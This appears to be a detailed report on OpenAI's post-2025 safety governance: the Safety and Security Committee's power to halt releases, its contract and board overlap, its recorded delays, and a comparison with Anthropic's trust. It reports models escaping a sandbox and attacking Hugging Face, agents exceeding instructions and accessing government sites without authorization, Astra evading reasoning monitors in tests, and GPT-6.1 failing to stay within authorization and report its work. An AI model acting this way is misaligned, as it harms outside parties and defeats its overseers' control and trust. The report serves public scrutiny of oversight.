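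A popular chief executive can lose to the board, as Market Basket's did when the majority owners supported the board. A supermarket also keeps its stores and warehouses when its managers leave. Much of OpenAI's value depended on employees who could leave within days, and its largest investor was ready to hire everyone who left.

OpenAI's nonprofit structure also contributed to the reversal. Investors could not vote the directors out, but the board had no voters or owner to appeal to when the staff, Microsoft and the other investors all turned against it.

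## The power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but had no regular procedure for stopping a model. OpenAI has since created one. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a release even when the model has passed the company's own tests. OpenAI confirmed this power in October 2025, in commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The published text is less clear about training runs and models used only internally, and OpenAI has not published the contract that should settle the matter.

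### From giving advice to delaying releases

The committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body whose recommendations the full board could ignore. Four directors initially led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Altman, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees also belonged to it, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for OpenAI, whose safety decisions the committee was supposed to examine.

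In September 2024, Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

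OpenAI's safety committee was to exercise its authority to delay a release "along with the full board", which could mean either that the committee could delay a model alone or that it needed the board's support. The board set out the details in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. At that time, the board could also have taken the power back by passing another resolution.

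### The 2025 restructuring

According to the Fletcher School, investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a for-profit business without caps on profits. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to convert. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no special say over safety.

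Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already begun a review that October, and she later hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI PBC, whose stockholders can earn unlimited returns. The Foundation received 26% of the stock, then worth about $130 billion, which implied a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft holds 27%, according to Fortune (2026). When the Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the cap, it also received a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company would then be worth roughly $5 trillion. Not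 For Private Gain objects that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed, which could bias the safety committee too.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI PBC through a special class of stock, Class N, that lets it appoint every director. Fortune describes the nonprofit as having ceded 74% of its control, but that figure is the share of the stock that others own. The Foundation does have less control than before 2025, because its directors used to manage the business themselves. They now appoint the people who manage it and keep a direct say only over safety and a few major corporate changes.

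In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, calls the nonprofit's loss of exclusive control over AGI "poignant" but regards the safety concessions as a significant win. OpenAI made these concessions in a 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General (the "California memorandum") and in parallel commitments to Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "a critical decision maker" on safety across the company.

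### Who can appoint and remove directors

Clause 2 of the California memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI PBC's directors. It also gives the board "the power and authority" to remove them, but omits the word "sole". Not For Private Gain attributed the omission to OpenAI PBC's charter, which also lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. The other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

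Such a vote would be hard to win against the Foundation. Suppose each share carries one vote, every holder votes, and the Foundation opposes the removal with its 26%. The other holders own 74% and need about 67%, so the holders of nine in ten of those shares would have to support the removal. Without Microsoft, they would have only 47%, which is not enough. If new share issues cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, fewer than eight in ten of the other shares would be enough.

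Stockholders also cannot choose the replacement, because only the Foundation can appoint one. Investors could therefore remove a few directors who had angered them, but could not take over the board. The risk of removal might still worry a director considering a vote against a profitable release. The SSC's chair does not face this risk because he is not on OpenAI PBC's board, and stockholders have no vote on who sits on the Foundation's board.

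The Foundation has some protection against losing these rights. OpenAI PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company, or alter its charter in ways that particularly harm the Class N stock. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to materially reduce its rights. But it may give up the Class N stock if its own board chooses to.

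### The mission-only rule

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation ordinarily balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. In a letter about the May 2025 plan, Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter changed this default. Clause 8 of the California memorandum records the change for safety and security issues, on which the directors may consider only the mission. The clause expressly excludes stockholders' financial interests.

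In the hypothetical release described earlier, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could lawfully put the $500 million gain ahead of the risk of disaster, but OpenAI PBC's directors are not allowed to consider that gain at all. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, they should not consider the rise in the value of its shares either.

However, directors could present the same considerations as arguments about the mission. A director could argue that the $500 million would pay for safety research, or that customers would otherwise go to a rival with weaker safeguards. Neither argument relies on enriching stockholders, and either might be true. A court would struggle to tell whether such an argument was sincere or hid a commercial motive. The rule therefore excludes the most direct commercial reason for a dangerous release, profit for stockholders, and gives directors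 who refuse such a release a very strong answer to a stockholder's complaint.

The rule also applies only to "safety and security issues", which the memorandum does not define beyond including everything the SSC decides. Not For Private Gain regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission. Whether the rule covers military contracts is also unclear. The group has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

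Finally, clause 8 is addressed to directors, but executives make most safety decisions. The clause does not directly govern what a vice-president may consider when she sets a launch date. Altman is both a director and the chief executive, so the clause plainly binds him when he acts as a director, but it is less clear how far it binds him when he acts as chief executive.

### What the committee may demand

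Before the restructuring, the committee belonged to the board that ultimately controlled the whole group. Afterwards, it belonged to a different company from the one that builds the models, and one company's committee cannot ordinarily give orders to another's employees. Clause 9 therefore required the two companies to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI PBC's actions on safety and security.

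An approval right can be stronger than a power to halt. If OpenAI PBC needs the committee's approval before each release, it cannot release a model until the committee approves it, whereas under a power to halt it can release the model unless the committee intervenes. Clause 9 points towards prior approval, but the word "effective" and the requirement that the right be "consistent with current practice" leave room for a looser arrangement. The practice OpenAI had publicly described consisted of briefings, reviews and a power to delay releases.

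The contract would show which kind of right the committee has. OpenAI must give it to California's attorney general, along with any material amendment, but does not have to publish it. Not For Private Gain (2026) says that the company has revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it is still in force, though the campaigners presume it is. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing a few paragraphs, without revealing any technical secrets.

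Clause 11 is clearer, and lets the SSC require "mitigation measures", up to halting the release of models or AI systems, even where the company's risk thresholds would permit release. Suppose a model scores just below the level at which OpenAI would require extra protection against biological misuse, the advisory group recommends release, and the chief executive agrees. If the SSC learns that the testers had only a week and never tried an obvious method of attack, it can halt the release, and the executives cannot cite the model's score as grounds to release it anyway.

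The committee can also demand less drastic measures, such as more testing, a smaller group of customers or closer monitoring. These can still be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring in August 2026 had a computing overhead of about 20%.

The committee can use these powers only if it knows what is happening. Clause 10 lets Kolter, the committee's chair, attend every meeting of OpenAI PBC's board and of that board's committees. He must also receive the information the board regularly gets and anything else it is sent about the safety and security of AI. These rights would have helped the directors of 2023 only a little, because they already sat on the top board and their complaint was that management had misinformed it. If executives keep a failed test from OpenAI PBC's directors, clause 10 does not entitle Kolter to hear about it.

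Other provisions could fill that gap. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can demand reports directly from the company's leadership. Clause 13 also entitles the Foundation to reasonable use of OpenAI PBC's models, research and employees for free. If the two companies disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could ask for ten engineers to repeat a safety test, and it should get them if the board backs the request. This is a large improvement on 2023, when the directors had almost nobody to check what they heard.

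It is unclear whether anyone has used clause 13 this way. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI PBC, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny the Foundation's oversight role. But a committee of part-time directors will struggle to check the work of thousands of employees without help.

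### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

In the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision. The board may then reverse the decision.

OpenAI wrote this version before the restructuring, when the nonprofit's board was the only top-level board, so it does not specify which of today's two boards may reverse a decision. It also lets "the Board" reverse decisions, while clause 11 lets the committee halt a release itself. A signed agreement with a state should prevail over a company policy, but employees would find the rules easier to follow if OpenAI made the two consistent.

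Executives have considerable influence over what the committee sees. If staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, which the company's leadership appoints, makes the final decision. A model outside the framework may never get the capability and safeguard reports that would alert a director to a problem.

Leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the framework, after hearing from the advisory group. The people who want to release a model can therefore change the thresholds it must meet. Under certain conditions, they can also lower the safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. The last words of clause 11 are especially valuable because a committee that could act only when a model broke the thresholds would lose its power whenever executives loosened them.

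OpenAI's published framework is out of date. The company committed to reviewing it at least once a year and to updating it before any model reached the "Critical" level. By early September 2026, OpenAI had classed Astra, a model it was preparing to release, as Critical in cybersecurity. It had not updated the framework since April 2025, though it had announced a rewrite in August. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the document dates to 2023.

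In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI's November 2026 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, says the SSC still oversees the conclusions of safety reviews.

### A release, a training run and internal use

Clause 11 expressly covers a committee vote to stop a new model the day before it launches in ChatGPT. It probably also covers a vote to stop OpenAI from offering an existing model in a riskier form, for example by publishing its weights, since the *Preparedness Framework* treats such a significant change as a new deployment. It is less certain that the clause covers withdrawing a model customers already use. Switching the model off would be a mitigation in the ordinary sense of the word, but "halting the release" more naturally means stopping a launch than recalling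 a model.

Suppose OpenAI wants to spend three months training a much more capable model, and the committee thinks the company could not control it. Clause 9 supports the committee, because the committee's oversight covers "model development and deployment" and training is part of development. A decision to train a model that might break into other companies' computers also looks like an action relating to safety and security, which would bring it within the approval right.

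OpenAI PBC could reply that the committee oversees the company's "processes and practices" for development, not each training run. It could add that the most drastic measure named in clause 11 is halting a release, so halting a training run goes further than the memorandum allows. The committee has the better argument, in part because OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level and a halt until the company has specified them. A committee that oversees safety in development would be of little use if it had to wait until a dangerous model was finished. But the company's argument has some basis, and the unpublished contract might support either side.

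In a third case, OpenAI does not plan to sell the model and instead gives thousands of copies of it access to the company's own systems to write code and run experiments. Nobody outside would call that a release, so the case for the committee's authority depends on the word "deployment" in clause 9. The *Preparedness Framework* uses that word broadly enough to include powerful agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that only OpenAI's staff use. Once a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, the framework also requires protection against misbehaving models before large-scale internal use.

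The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives less support for a power over internal use, because it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and covers internal models only in some cases where they might get around human oversight. The company's November 2026 account provides for a safety review before internal use, with the Safety and Security Committee overseeing the result. The committee can therefore probably examine internal use, but whether it can forbid that use depends on how the contract defines deployment.

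In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved no release, so a committee that could stop only public launches would have had no power over the tests that led to it.

### Whether the committee could force a release

The SSC almost certainly cannot order OpenAI to release a model. Its approval right lets it accept or refuse only what somebody else proposes. Clause 11 also lets it require mitigation measures, but releasing a model does not normally reduce its dangers. The closest case might be a model that finds security flaws, which the committee could make OpenAI give to hospitals and power companies before other customers so that they could repair their systems. Even then, the committee would be setting a condition on a release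 that OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI PBC's board can order a release over its executives' objections, as any board can. If the PBC's board refuses, the Foundation's board can replace its members and, according to OpenAI, can do so "at any time". The mission-only rule and the Foundation's own charitable duty would require both boards to justify the release by the mission. The committee could still halt the release, so a board determined to go ahead would first have to persuade the committee or change its membership.

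This arrangement favors caution, which is sensible when an unnecessary delay would do much less harm than a disaster. A delay can also do harm, for example if the model would help to develop a vaccine, and the committee may weigh that harm because it concerns the mission. But the committee can act on this concern only by approving what the company proposes.

### The overlap between the two boards

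The Foundation's board appoints OpenAI PBC's directors, and it has appointed most of its own members. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI PBC's board. In July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that each runs a company that is a large enough OpenAI customer to feature on OpenAI's website.

According to Neowin, OpenAI had the boards overlap to avoid fragmented governance. The argument has some force. Directors who sit on both boards hear about a problem at the same time as the people running the business, without waiting for a report from another company. Both companies have the same mission, and on safety the mission-only rule gives a director essentially the same duty on either board. Two boards with no members in common might also spend months disputing which of them was in charge, while the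 model in question was held back or released.

But having identical safety duties on both boards does not remove the pressure of a director's other duties. A director who sits on both might vote in January, on OpenAI PBC's board, for a budget that relies on launching a model in June. If the safety committee then wants in May to delay the launch until autumn, and the Foundation's board discusses whether to support it, she would have to disregard the stockholders' interests. Yet she approved the spending, knows which payments are due, and will have to explain the shortfall to the stockholders at their next meeting. Not For Private Gain argues that even a conscientious director would find this difficult to do consistently.

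If most of the directors are in practice loyal to the business, the Foundation's power to replace the company's board is worth very little, because the directors would have to dismiss themselves. The campaigners suggest that this power would then mainly protect the directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. They cite a Financial Times article that described special voting rights of this kind as a common way to entrench a company's founders.

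The California memorandum has three weak remedies for the overlap between the two boards. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, but OpenAI PBC's own compliance officer helps to provide it. Most of OpenAI PBC's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation had to have at least one director besides Kolter who did not serve on OpenAI PBC's board.

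### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI filled that last position on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When he was appointed, he was a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models.

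Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that the official would join the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI PBC. The Foundation, which is the better authority on its own appointment, says he is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. A vote on both boards would have disqualified him from filling the position.

According to a footnote in the announcement, Christiano will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That is his government title, so presumably he will stay out of the government's dealings with OpenAI. If the recusal applied to his work for the Foundation, he could hardly serve on the safety committee.

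Paul Christiano's appointment answers part of the case made by critics, who had asked for a second independent director with relevant expertise. Few people have more of that expertise, and he is also willing to criticize the company. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his warning that AI could soon create a real risk of people irreversibly losing control of it, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The Foundation cited this independence as a reason for choosing him, and said its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

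Adding Christiano to the committee does not give its Foundation-only directors a majority. If the members named in 2024 are all still there, the committee now has five: Kolter and Christiano, who serve only the Foundation, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who also sit on OpenAI PBC's board. If an ordinary majority decides, Kolter and Christiano would need one of the other three to vote with them to halt a release. Those three may be willing, since Kolter has testified that the committee formally asked for two delays before Christiano joined it.

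The full Foundation board is the larger uncertainty. If nobody has left, it has eleven members after the 2026 appointments, nine of whom also sit on OpenAI PBC's board. The memorandum requires OpenAI to keep the committee and its power to halt releases, and to give California advance notice of any material change in the committee's authority. It named Kolter as chair on the day the restructuring took effect, but does not guarantee that he or any other member will stay. Even if the board could not lawfully abolish the committee's veto, it might still be able to appoint members who would not use it.

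## What the safety committee has done with its power

The only sworn public account of how the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) uses its veto comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. On 12 May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes more of the transcript, where he added that the committee had often asked for information or more data, which had also delayed models. He said it had met no pushback.

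Kolter's account leaves out which models the committee delayed, what worried it and how long the delays lasted. The committee gained its power to delay releases in September 2024, so it could have made the two requests at any time in the next twenty months, before or after the restructuring. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that in November 2025 he would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he said in open court how many delays it had requested, with no obvious harm to the company. OpenAI could probably disclose the dates and the general reasons as well.

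Kolter's testimony helped OpenAI defend itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission. His number is still probably right, because he was under oath and OpenAI's executives would know if he had invented a delay. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, also reported the two formal requests.

Kolter said that the committee asked for data "prior to final review". If he meant the committee's own review, it examines at least some models before launch, instead of waiting for a director to object. That would be closer to the approval right in the California memorandum than what OpenAI used to describe publicly.

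Informal delays may matter more than formal ones, though a count of formal requests would leave them out. Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model on a Tuesday, and on the Friday before, the committee asks for the results of a test that takes two weeks. The launch is delayed without a vote, and no one has to accuse the executives of carelessness.

### Testing before the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested whether anyone was overseeing OpenAI's research. OpenAI had been measuring its agents' hacking ability, and took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack.

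OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests before the attack. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. Not For Private Gain's campaigners, citing OpenAI's own account, say the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". They say that the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, that OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later, and that the attack came the following weekend.

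The advice of 27 June therefore came from responders inside the company. OpenAI has been less specific about who approved the resumption on 7 July. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September, called the decision to continue testing "reckless" in a letter to Altman and complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details.

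It is unclear whether the SSC knew about any of this before the attack. If its members heard in June that agents were misbehaving and accepted the responders' advice, they shared in a bad judgement. If they heard nothing, the reporting failed, as stockholders alleged it had at Blue Bell. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee as governing safety practices "across all of OpenAI", so a repeated failure to contain models under test was clearly within its remit.

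The committee's role after the attack is better documented. In July, a spokesperson said OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). In the resulting report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The admission was fairly candid, and the committee may deserve some credit for it. But the committee was a poor choice to oversee the part of the inquiry that concerned what its own members had known, because they had an interest in the answer.

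### The training pauses of August and September

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some for Astra. It paused some larger runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted the largest of them, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes all of these as things "we" did, which could mean the safety team, Altman, the directors or all of them. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decisions to reporters on 1 September, but that doesn't show who made them (Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* (2026)). The *Preparedness Framework* leaves such decisions to executives, so executives most likely ordered the pause, though the committee could have asked for it first.

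An independent committee is most useful when a company is deciding whether to restart a paused training run. Few people at OpenAI probably wanted to continue as usual in the weeks after its agents attacked another company, but by late August someone had to judge that the new protections were good enough to resume an expensive run. OpenAI wrote that it restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not say who judged them sufficient.

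In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). This statement also came from the company as a whole.

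On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to keep the pause until independent oversight existed. They evidently thought that Altman could end the pause and that the committee did not yet provide the oversight they wanted. They also asked him to protect whistleblowers, which is relevant to the committee because OpenAI's earlier board learned of Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test from an employee.

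### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after classing it as Critical in cybersecurity. The company had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws with little human help. The results were encouraging but left room for disagreement. On OpenAI's test of attempts to trick models into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although OpenAI had other safeguards besides the model's own refusals.

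OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a step backwards. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misconduct. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A cautious director might have wanted this fixed before launch, while another might have accepted it because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

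OpenAI wrote that "we believe" Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Neither of its two announcements mentions the SSC, but the committee treats its proceedings as confidential, so the omission is only weak evidence that it wasn't involved. If management briefed the committee's members on Astra, as The Decoder reported it would for major releases, the members either approved the release or let it go ahead. Paul Christiano could not have taken part as a member, because he joined six days after the launch.

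The US government's role in OpenAI's releases is better known than the committee's. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed Astra before its release under a voluntary scheme that can give them access to a model for up to 30 days. In June, the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). A late or partial launch in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the committee intervened.

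### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also said it is hard to train a model to respect limits without making it give up whenever a task gets hard. GPT-6.1 gave up less often than earlier models but was worse at respecting limits.

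Beaumont attributes the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not be the one deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Jackson means that OpenAI acted without the government, which leaves open whether executives acted without the committee.

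According to Jain, GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own standard, so the executives had a reason to hold it back regardless of what the committee thought. The committee's special power is to stop a model that has passed the company's tests and that the executives want to sell. Astra would have been a test of that power only if the executives had wanted to release it anyway, and OpenAI has said nothing to suggest that they did.

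The decision shows that OpenAI's management can give up a planned launch for safety reasons, which is good for the public. It also makes the committee harder to judge, because the committee has fewer chances to stop a model when management does so first.

### An outside check on OpenAI's promises

The most detailed public assessment of the committee comes from people who opposed the restructuring. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote it for Not For Private Gain in September 2026, with Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. They still call the restructuring "a major loss for the public". They compared each of 20 commitments that OpenAI had made to the attorneys general with what was publicly known.

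| Rating | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain, or to be determined | 3 |

The campaigners rated the largest group of commitments "presumed compliant", which mostly means that they saw no sign of a breach. Their method is limited here because a breach of several of these commitments would leave no public sign. This group includes the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The campaigners rated OpenAI compliant on the power to halt releases, relying on Kolter's testimony, and called it encouraging that the committee had been able to use its authority. This suggests that they weren't only trying to embarrass the company.

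The campaigners have a stronger case on the Foundation's apparent lack of oversight staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and by September it still had no chief executive. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, so the committee has a lot of work to check. The campaigners rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with its commitment to supply staff and resources. That rating is fair, although the company may have lent the committee staff without announcing it.

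On the same day that Kolter told the court about the delays, Bret Taylor described the Foundation as a grantmaking organization. His description adds to the concern because it left out the Foundation's most important power over the company.

The campaigners also rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with the mission-only rule, but their case here is less convincing. They argue that the Hugging Face incident and others call into question whether OpenAI puts safety first. But engineers can misjudge a test even if no director thought about profit. Showing a breach of the rule would require evidence of what the directors considered, such as minutes or emails.

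One of the critics' objections was that OpenAI had no second director serving only the Foundation. Christiano's appointment has since addressed this. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, calls the appointment the bare minimum.

Both groups of critics also point to directors' business interests, including those of committee member Adam D'Angelo. He runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that he holds shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. Companies in which he has a stake could lose money if a release were delayed for long, though this does not show that he would vote for an unsafe one. If Kolter and Christiano favored a halt, his could be the deciding vote.

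OpenAI must publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year, and could use it to answer many of the campaigners' questions. It had not published the first report by early September 2026, when the assessment appeared. The campaigners want the report to cover how and when the committee has used its authority, what resources the committee has, and what the committee heard about the incidents. They also ask OpenAI to release the board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. OpenAI could describe each delay in a few lines, giving the month, the type of risk and what changed before launch. The public would learn far more from that than from Kolter's number, and it would not help an attacker.

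### Who prepares the evidence

Part-time directors can judge only what the staff show them, so changes among the safety staff affect the committee even when its formal powers stay the same. The dispute over the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, matters for this reason. In May, Kolter listed the team among the groups that work on safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times's report that the company had disbanded the team, telling Constantin that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when Constantin added this reply. She acknowledged that she should have asked the company for comment before publishing. *OpenAI Report Card* treats the closure as a fact and dates it to just before the Hugging Face incident. The Financial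 Times dates it to the end of July, which would be about two weeks after the attack, so the timing does not support the suggestion that closing the team left OpenAI exposed.

Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. Constantin worries that no single team assesses all the risks together. For example, a model might be only moderately good at biology and hacking, yet dangerous to a laboratory whose computers it could break into. Two specialists could each report an acceptable risk, and the committee might never hear about the combined one.

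OpenAI's arrangement may avoid that problem, because one head of safety can consider the subjects together. But much of what reaches the committee then probably passes through one executive, who also explains the company's release decisions in public. The previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. The committee could protect itself by questioning the specialists directly, without Jain in the room, and by asking an outside laboratory to repeat an occasional test. It is not publicly known whether the committee does either.

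### What two delays can show

The committee has real power, since its members twice read enough about a model to object to its release, and the company delayed it. The number of delays is much weaker evidence of how independent the committee is, because executives who expect a refusal may fix a weak model or postpone it themselves before asking for approval.

The number of delays is weak evidence of a committee's effect on safety, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two companies each prepare 20 models, 8 of which have weak safeguards. At the first, the executives respect the committee and repair 6 of the weak models before submitting them. The committee delays the other 2, so no weak model reaches the public. At the second, the executives submit every model without repairs. The committee delays the 2 worst and misses the other 6 weak models, which go on sale. Both chairs could truthfully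 testify that their committees had delayed two models and met no pushback.

The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's executives accepted that the committee had the final word, or that its requests were easy to grant, such as an extra week of tests on a minor product. Holding back a flagship model for six months while a rival launched its own would be a much harder test of the committee's authority.

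According to Kolter's evidence, the committee had not faced that test by May 2026. If nobody pushed back, the committee did not have to overcome determined executives to secure either formal delay. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also had clear legal authority, and discovered its limits only when staff and investors resisted. The SSC has a stronger written mandate than they did, but no one outside OpenAI knows what would happen if Altman insisted on a release and the committee refused.

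The best evidence of the committee's independence would be a case in which executives recommended a release, the committee stopped it, and the company lost money by complying. The next best would be records of what executives changed because they expected the committee to object. OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for that reason, but the researchers' concerns, the investigations OpenAI was facing, or its executives' own judgement may have mattered more, and an outsider cannot tell which did.

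This kind of influence also depends on staff expecting the committee to look at their work. People preparing a major launch know that the committee's members will get a briefing. The responders who advised on 27 June that an evaluation could continue were dealing with what seemed to be a technical problem in a test, and they may have had no reason to think a director would ask about it.

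## Anthropic's trust, its founders' votes and its board

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but it does not choose the directors of the company that builds the models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), by contrast, chooses four of the company's seven directors but, with one narrow exception, can stop a model only through them. All four would have to vote together, because one defection would give the other side a majority. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's committee, was one of the trust's first members.

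### How the trust works

Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as a child who will inherit it. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which has an aim instead of beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, say it shares the company's aim of combining profit with the safe development of AI and the interests of the people it affects. As Anthropic's outside counsel, the three lawyers helped design the trust, so they know its terms well but are hardly neutral about its merits.

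Trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about each appointment but don't need their consent. Each term lasts a year, so trustees regularly decide whether to keep a colleague. Anthropic's influence over the membership is therefore strongest at the start and should fade as trustees choose their successors.

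The trustees can ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or when the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. Under these terms, a trustee who asked for the results of a dangerous-capability test should get them, but she would have to know that the test had taken place before she could ask.

Delaware law lets the terms of a purpose trust name someone to enforce it, because such a trust has no beneficiaries who could sue. Anthropic's trust agreement names the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees are supposed to weigh these stockholders' financial interests against everyone else's safety, so if the trustees were too timid in protecting safety, the people with the right to sue would often benefit.

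### From one director to four

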